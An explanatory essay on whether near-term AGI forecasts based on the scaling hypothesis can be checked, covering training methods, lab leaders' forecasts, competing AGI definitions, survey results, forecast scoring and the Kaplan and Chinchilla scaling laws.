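# Can Forecasts of Near-Term AGI Based on the Scaling Hypothesis Be Checked?

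## What does the scaling hypothesis claim, and what is forecast from it?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems built with today's methods will become much more capable and reliable as developers give them more computation and data, perhaps up to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and the date a forecaster gives depends a good deal on the definition used. In most versions of the hypothesis, reaching AGI may take some incremental technical advances but does not require a fundamentally new idea.

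Many people at the companies that build the largest models hold some form of this view. The heads of several of those companies expect AGI, or something they describe in similar terms, within a few years.

### How developers train a language model, and where they add computation

The systems in question are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next.

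Training starts from random parameters. The training program runs a passage of text through the network, compares the network's probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. Progress is measured by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss cannot reach zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

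This stage is called pretraining, and for years it used nearly all the added computation. Developers scale it up with more parameters, more text, or both.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with tests, and training makes the kinds of output that received high grades more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the computation, because the model may try one problem many times and write thousands of tokens each time.

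Developers can also use more computation after training. A model can write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, or produce many candidate answers from which a checker picks one. Neither method changes the model's parameters. Finally, a company can run a team of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, with tools such as a web browser or a command line, until it finishes a task or stops without finishing. A team splits a large job among many agents, some of which may check the others' work.

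People who disagree about whether scaling has stalled may mean different things by "scale", such as pretraining and agents. Pretraining has a natural measure, the loss. For reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and teams of agents, the usual measure is success on a chosen set of tasks, so the result depends on which tasks are chosen. Costs also differ, because a company pays for training once per model but for long reasoning and agents every time somebody uses them.

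### Where the hypothesis came from

Discussions of the scaling hypothesis often start with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton gives similar accounts of speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two techniques that seem to keep improving indefinitely with more computation. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both forms of learning, and a model that tries many lines of reasoning before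 it answers is doing something close to search.

People sometimes draw more from Sutton's essay than it supports. It gives no date for AGI and does not claim that any existing method is sufficient. In his history of speech recognition, statistical methods called hidden Markov models beat systems built on human knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning then overtook hidden Markov models. Computation-heavy methods won each time, but the leading method at a given moment did not always stay ahead.

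The case for present methods in particular came from OpenAI's GPT language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of internet text, yet it could do arithmetic, translate into English and unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in its input.

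The independent writer Gwern Branwen had expected the returns to scale to fade at around 100 billion parameters. When they did not, Gwern wrote the best-known statement of the idea, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay describes intelligence as the product of simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at enormous scale. It also argues that predicting text should lead to more than imitation. A small network can lower its loss by memorising sums, but an internet-sized body of text contains far too many to memorise, so at some point the most compact way to predict them is to do the arithmetic. On this account, training larger networks on more data pushes them away from shortcuts and towards general procedures.

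Gwern also acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Researchers had by then fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data or its training computation, and these suggested that the loss could fall much further. But the formulas did not predict "what real-world capabilities each additional decrement translates into". Standard benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models, had given little hint of what GPT-3 would be able to do. Gwern called the hypothesis "difficult to prove in advance rather than as a fait accompli", which is still a fair description of the problem. In a follow-up two years later, Gwern reported that scaling was continuing and that "the curves have not bent".

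### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about scaling usually contain three separate claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

1. A model's prediction error keeps falling, by a predictable amount, as developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. Useful capability and reliability keep rising with scale.
3. This is enough to reach AGI, and to reach it soon.

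The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you*, written when GPT-3 was the leading model, set out the enthusiasts' argument for getting from GPT to AGI. The first step of that argument is claim 1, "Loss scaling will continue." The post nonetheless predicted that larger models would be no smarter than GPT-3 in any way that mattered and would stay weak at abstract reasoning. The prediction about reasoning was wrong, but the models that disproved it had a great deal of reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use, as well as more pretraining. Its failure is therefore better evidence for the broad form of claim 2 than for the idea that lower loss brings reasoning by itself.

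The gap between claims 1 and 2 exists because the loss is an average over all the text. Most tokens are easy. A small drop in the average might come from slightly better guesses at common phrases, or it might come from getting the hard step of a proof right, and the average is the same either way. Reliability complicates this further. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent succeeds at each with a probability of 99%, and any error is fatal. It then finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time. A change too small to notice on single questions can decide whether a system is usable for long work. (Real agents can catch some of their own errors, so the arithmetic is only an illustration.)

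Claim 3 is true only if the gains also extend to nearly all cognitive work, including work that no program can grade, and continue at scales that nobody has tried. For this to happen "soon", enough money, chips, electricity and data must also be available in time.

Whether scaling is enough to produce AGI is also a separate question from whether AGI will arrive soon. A researcher writing in IT Brief UK guessed that AGI would arrive in 2027–28, but thought that continued scaling of current language models probably would not produce it. The researcher's team is building Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. If AGI did arrive in 2028 by that route, forecasts of 2028 would be right about the date, but the result would not support the scaling hypothesis. Someone could also believe that scaling is enough but that the necessary scale is decades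 away.

### The forecasts that are still open

The forecast closest to its deadline comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In a submission dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The company's published summary contains the forecast: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributed the expectation to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and listed four properties that such systems would have:

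- intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- the ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work;
- the ability to reason autonomously through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a good employee would;
- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

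That statement is more specific than most of its kind, but it gives no probability, and someone would have to judge what counts as matching a Nobel laureate. As of early December 2026, the period it covers has a few months left.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has been shortening his forecast. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) reported a stricter definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Its article, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), also traced his earlier statements. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest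 bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. The latest date implied by his forecasts therefore moved from spring 2031 in April to autumn 2029 in October, about a year and a half earlier. One reason The Paper reported for the change is progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. That progress is evidence about specialised models of biology and bears only indirectly on the scaling of general systems.

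Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks more often of a "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. His statements about its timing are hard to reconcile. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An ABC News headline from July 2026 was *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Yet *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December 2026. The term has no agreed threshold, and Altman attached no date to it. In the same interview, he said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. The one dated forecast in his 2025 essay that is still open is tentative. It is that robots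 able to do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027.

OpenAI's president went further than any of these. When the company introduced its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, he said that, in his personal opinion, OpenAI had finally built an AGI, according to *L'intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique* (Rakt, 2026).

The shortest forecast comes from State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field published on 8 October by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital. The report ends with nine predictions for the following year. Most describe an event that an outsider could look for, such as a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The last, as listed in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), reads in full "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether anyone will be able to grade that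 forecast, points out that without a definition one person can announce in a year's time that AGI is here, another can answer that it is far off, and neither can prove the other wrong. Lee also allows that leaving out the definition may be more honest, because whoever picks the definition largely picks the date. Even if that justifies the omission, readers can't use the forecast without a definition.

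Critics of the scaling hypothesis have also made forecasts that are still open. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, began his predictions for 2026 with "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." He would face the same difficulty in showing that his forecast had come true.

### Why the third claim is the contested one

In the autumn of 2026, one senior figure at a leading company thought AGI had arrived, the head of a rival company thought it was two to three years away, and an investor who follows both companies expected it the next year. All three had seen much the same public models, so some of their disagreement must come from what they mean by AGI.

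The evidence is much better for claim 1 than for claim 3. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive signal because the laws have shown empirical regularity. That supports claim 1. Claim 2 can also be tested, since anyone with access to successive models can give them the same tasks. For claim 3, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster's "70%" predictions can be checked against thousands of past days, but nobody has a record of correct and incorrect dates for AGI under an agreed definition. Each AGI forecast also has to extend a trend beyond the range anyone has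 measured.

Policy nevertheless depends mostly on claim 3. A government could accept that prediction error will keep falling without changing its policies. Anthropic used its date for powerful AI to argue for tighter export controls on chips, government testing of models for national security risks, and 50 additional gigawatts of dedicated power by 2027. A country that expected AGI in the 2040s would have little reason to add that much power so quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top laboratories, put AGI one to four years away. If those forecasters are right, they write, governments would have to do much of their preparation far faster, or it might come too late.

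People could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about what to do. Altman now wants limits on how fast and how far companies may let AI improve itself, while Hassabis warned in his October interview that laws written before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and worse than no laws. A shared definition of AGI would not settle the date either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

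## What would make a forecast of AGI checkable?

Anyone can check a forecast that names an event, a date and a probability, provided somebody has the job of deciding whether the event happened. "A 70% chance of rain at Geneva airport tomorrow" is easy to check because the airport has a rain gauge. Statements about AGI tend to lack two or three of these elements. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI may create an internal AGI-level system by the end of 2026, according to the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.ua (*OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*). His statement gives a clear date but no probability, since "may" is compatible with any probability above zero. People outside OpenAI also cannot easily inspect an internal system to decide whether it is AGI-level.

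Forecasting platforms use resolution criteria to specify the event, the date and how to judge whether a forecast came true. For AGI, most of the difficulty is in defining the event.

### The definitions in use, and who would judge them

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most tasks, most working hours or most wages, and the charter does not specify who decides whether the definition has been met. This became a commercial problem because Microsoft was to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could earn its early investors the maximum profit they were due, about $100 billion.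 In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. New terms on 27 April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied.

The panel was therefore gone about four months before OpenAI might have needed it. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company had built an AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked at the briefing whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

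AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses two other definitions in its surveys of AI researchers, both given in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. These definitions are fine for collecting opinions, but it would be hard to judge whether either had been met. A single task that machines couldn't do better and more cheaply would refute a claim of HLMI, but nobody could test every task to confirm one. Statistics on the actual use of AI wouldn't settle the question either, because the definitions don't depend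 on adoption.

Some definitions compare AI with the most capable people. Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" uses Nobel laureates as the standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives another definition in a footnote: a commercial AI system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. To check whether an AI met such a definition, a judge would need the best specialists in hundreds of fields to take the same tests.

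The main text of that post has a more workable version. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. To count as AGI for LEAP, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The event to forecast is that more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. This guarantees an answer, but it means panellists are forecasting their own future opinions.

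In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the forecasting platform Metaculus defines such a system as a single piece of software that passes every test on a list. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money betting site, the system must first reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine. Sarma and colleagues mention that some of Metaculus's AGI criteria include robotics. A list of tests is much easier to judge than a phrase like "most work", but it can give an odd answer, because a system that did every office job in the world would still fail if it could not pass the robotics tests.

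*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten domains, each worth 10%, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a critic of scaling, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, so people who expect very different things from present methods accept the definition.

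The total score is the weak part. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions should earn nine points towards general intelligence for being fast. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, and proposes a measure that depends on coherence across domains. GPT-5's ten scores have an arithmetic mean of 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because one of them is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

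| Definition | What the AI must do | Physical work | Limit on cost | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not stated | None | Nobody, since the Microsoft clause ended |
| HLMI | Beat workers at every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Nobody |
| Full automation of labor | Beat workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Nobody |
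| Beating top experts | Beat the best people at the vast majority of desk tasks | Excluded | None stated | Not stated |
| LEAP | Beat strong professionals at 90% of desk tasks in every desk occupation | Excluded | Five times human cost | A majority of the panel |
| Metaculus | Pass every test on a list | Some robotics | None | The platform |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten cognitive domains | Excluded | None | Anyone who runs the tests |

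Some definitions of AGI are so loose that existing systems already meet them. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework with several levels of AGI classes systems like ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", according to a comparison of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

In late 2026 the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030, while LEAP's experts had given a median of 2050 that spring. It is tempting to put the gap down to the definitions, but the forecasters are different people too. Even the same criteria can produce different dates. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question showed an expected date in 2036. (Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since Manifold shows a mean, which a few very late guesses can pull upwards.)

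The 2023 AI Impacts survey comes closer to an experiment because it assigned questions to respondents at random. Its 2,778 respondents had published at six leading AI venues. The HLMI question had 1,714 answers, and the question on full automation of labor had 774. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

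Taken literally, this makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. Full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI, but its forecast date was 69 years later. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found much later dates for full automation than for HLMI, with a 50% chance only after 122 years.

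Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after respondents had considered particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete jobs may have made the obstacles more vivid. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines, although the question's wording ruled this out. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake in their own summary, which describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

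In a second experiment within the first, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, and the other half gave dates for fixed probabilities. The first group's 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away, and the second group's was 17. So the answer from one population of researchers in one autumn ranged from about 2040 to 2116, depending on how the question was asked. A lab leader's "two to three years" and a survey's "2047" can be compared only after someone has checked that they refer to the same event.

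### What a single event can show about a forecaster

Even with a settled definition of AGI, a single outcome can prove a forecast flatly wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If someone gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and it doesn't, they can fairly reply that things with a 30% chance happen often. Checking a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts, and the first arrival of AGI is a single event.

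A scoring rule can measure the accuracy of forecasts across many questions. The most common is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on five invented questions about AI milestones.

| Question | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
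| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.293 | | 0.172 |

The bold forecaster did worse than a person who said 50% every time. But if question 1 had been the only one to come due, the bold forecaster would have looked far better, at 0.0025 against 0.09. A verdict based on the arrival of AGI alone would be a verdict of that kind. (Five questions are still too few to say much about either person's calibration.)

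The rule also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*. One weakness of the Brier score is that it adds little penalty for extreme confidence. If AGI arrives, someone who gave it 5% scores 0.90 and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 1.00. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what happened, separates them more sharply, at 3.0 and 6.9. Developers use the same formula as the loss when they train language models.

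A forecast can be scored only if it gives its probability as a number. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100% on their test was "unlikely in the next year". This specifies an event and a deadline, but one reader will take "unlikely" to mean 30% and another 3%.

Forecasters need many events to build a track record, and AGI cannot provide them, so they have to use other questions. LEAP asks for predictions such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips, an example that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from *The Economist*. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which are more closely related to AGI. They name two developments that should make planners rethink long timelines: AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI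 research. They also recommend conditional questions, of the form "if governments or companies do X, what is the chance of Y?" These forecasts can be scored only if X happens, but Sarma and colleagues recommend them mainly because decision-makers can use the answers to judge what difference a policy would make.

None of this fully replaces the missing track record. A forecaster can be well calibrated about next year's benchmarks and still be badly wrong about 2035, because the long-range forecast depends on things that short-range forecasts don't test.

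### Which results should change anyone's mind

Even without a record, a result can favour one side of the dispute. How far it does so depends on what each side expected beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on view A ÷ probability of the result on view B)

To update on a result, a reader should multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose view A is that scaling will produce AGI by 2030, and view B is that it will not. The two sides agree on a milestone for the end of 2027, which A's supporters give an 80% chance and B's supporters give 20%. If the milestone arrives, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. A reader who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1 in favour of A, or 80%. For a reader who started at 10%, odds of 1 to 9 should become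 4 to 9, or about 31%. If the deadline passes without the milestone, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the reader who started at even odds should drop to 20%.

If both sides gave a benchmark gain a 95% probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing the gain does not change the odds, however impressive the new score is.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 has an example of each sort. Both concern METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast that the longest horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster said 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result did very little to show which group forecast best,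 because their forecasts were so similar. It did suggest that all three groups might have underestimated the pace of progress, since more than seven months of the year remained.

The groups were further apart on when an AI would manage tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The public's published median implies only that its probability for 2028 was below 50%, but suppose it was 15%. If an AI managed such tasks by 2028, that would favour the superforecasters' view over the public's by 50 to 15, a little more than three to one.

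A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast, and only the people in the dispute can say what their cruxes are. A sceptic may expect AI to master long software tasks, because a computer can grade software, and still think AGI is decades away. That sceptic would also give the milestone 80%, and the ratio would fall to 1. Outsiders who assign the probabilities after the event will be tempted to give low ones to the view they oppose. They also can't multiply two fourfold ratios to get sixteen unless, on each view, learning one result wouldn't change the probability of the other, which is rarely true of two coding benchmarks.

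### The charge that the hypothesis cannot fail

Some critics object that no result could count against the scaling hypothesis. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) accept this objection for only one of two versions of the hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version, in which a model's error falls as a power law of training compute, from a strong one, in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. The weak version would fail if error stopped falling as compute increased. They think the strong version cannot fail, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a model gains no new ability at one size, a larger model still might.

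Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument works against people who treat surprise as part of the hypothesis, but not against everyone who thinks capability rises with scale. A written prediction that the 80% time horizon will pass eight hours by 2028, for example, is a claim about capability that could turn out to be false. They propose registering predictions in advance and using several metrics, since a harsh pass-or-fail measure can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. They also doubt that human tests measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists trust such tests partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and nobody can assume that language models follow the same pattern. That doubt also applies to the ten-domain score, which appeared a year later and takes its structure from human test results.

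A supporter whose prediction fails can still defend the scaling hypothesis in two ways. The first is to say that the model needed more compute. No number of failures could disprove the claim that some amount of compute is enough, although one success would prove it. The second is to broaden the meaning of "scaling". Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, asked whether developers could "keep scaling LLMs++", where the "++" could cover many additional methods. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and teams of agents all came into wide use after the early scaling laws, and supporters now count all of them as scaling.

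The reply to the first point is that forecasts of AGI within a few years come with a date. If someone predicts AGI by the end of 2027 and it hasn't arrived by then, the forecast has failed, even if developers ran short of chips. A supporter who doesn't want a chip shortage to count against the scaling hypothesis can instead list specific things a model will do if it is trained with ten times today's largest amount of compute. The supporter then can't blame a lack of compute if such a model fails to do them.

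On the second point, the supporters have a fair case about the past. Sutton's 2019 essay named search as well as learning, so reinforcement learning and long reasoning were hardly added later to rescue the hypothesis. Their case is weaker for the future unless they say now what would fall outside the hypothesis. Long-term memory, where GPT-5 scores zero, is an obvious test case. If later models improve because developers train the same kind of model for longer, the improvement counts as a result of scaling. But it may take a new mechanism that keeps rewriting the model's parameters during use, and supporters should have to say beforehand whether that would be an incremental advance or the fundamentally new idea that was supposed to be unnecessary.

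Supporters make the opposite complaint, that sceptics find a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", with criteria that shift as AI masters tasks once thought to need human intellect. The sceptic's claim that "no amount of scaling will produce AGI" has the reverse logical form, since a single success would refute it. The way to protect it is therefore to deny that the success was real.

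The forum essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* shows how that could happen even to a careful sceptic. It puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, which is more precise than anything the lab leaders have offered. But it defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, which excludes a large set of inefficiently learned skills. If a system met LEAP's threshold in 2031 through breadth of training alone, the panel could vote that AGI exists, and a reader of the essay could answer that the system only has skills. Choosing a test of learning speed now would prevent that argument. The AI Impacts survey already includes one, in which a system must beat novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play.

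Changing a test is still sometimes right. Companies may train a model on questions very like those in a benchmark, which makes the score weak evidence of the ability being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones. The sceptic had a good reason to reject the original score if the model does much worse on the new version, but has moved the goalpost if it does about as well.

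### Rewriting one forecast so that it can fail

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years. His forecast is a good test case because its window is still long. Both reported versions of his definition concern cognitive abilities, so the ten-domain test suits them better than a definition based on jobs. A full question might read as follows.

*Will an AI system reach the level of a well-educated adult in every one of ten cognitive domains by 31 October 2029?*

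- The system is one model or product with a fixed set of tools. It uses the same set-up for every task and gets no human help. An unreleased system counts if its developer lets the judges test it.
- It must earn at least 9 of the 10 points in each domain, as the October 2025 paper defines them. A high total does not make up for a low score in one domain.
- The judges write new tasks and keep them secret until testing ends. Adults with university degrees attempt the same tasks, and the system passes a task type if it does at least as well as the median adult.
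- The developer must have finished the system by 31 October 2029. The judges then have six months to test it.
- Five judges decide by majority and publish every score. When the question opens, AI companies name two of them, prominent sceptics name two, and those four choose the fifth.
- If no system passes, the answer is no, including when a company claims success but refuses access. If the panel never forms, nobody scores the question.

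Hassabis would still have to supply the probability. "Expects" suggests one above 50%. If he said 75% and Marcus said 5%, their Brier scores would be 0.06 and 0.90 after a yes, and 0.56 and 0.0025 after a no. The likelihood ratio for a yes would be 15 in Hassabis's favor.

A question this precise can exclude a highly capable system. The speed domain includes reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse, so a system that could run a research laboratory might fail because it is slow with a mouse. A second question with the same date and judges, but with LEAP's threshold for professional work, would cover that case.

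## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

A scaling law gives a forecast that is easy to check. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses (prediction errors), and use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model before anyone has trained it. Once the larger model is trained, they compare its actual loss with the forecast. This directly tests whether loss keeps falling by a predictable amount as models grow. Separate tests of whether lower loss leads to useful abilities have had much more mixed results.

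### The first laws, and advice that turned out wrong

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. It depended very little on the shape of the network. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

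Each of these followed a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided that data and compute were plentiful. For compute, spent in the best way, the law was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The returns are regular, but they are expensive. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

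"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. According to the paper's fits, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this pattern. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was considerably larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

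Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
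- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and found the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

All three methods indicated that model size and data should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about threefold.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two main reasons for the disagreement. The first concerns the size of the steps in which training changes the parameters. Developers shrink these steps over the run on a schedule that they set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule and took the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. But the steps are still large at that point, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to stop there. This made shorter runs look worse than they were, which helped tilt the advice towards larger models. The second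 reason is that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best model size does not follow a perfectly straight trend as compute grows, so extrapolating from very small models gives a different result.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. They predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large test collection, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The earlier power laws had fitted their data well over many orders of magnitude but were a poor guide to model size.

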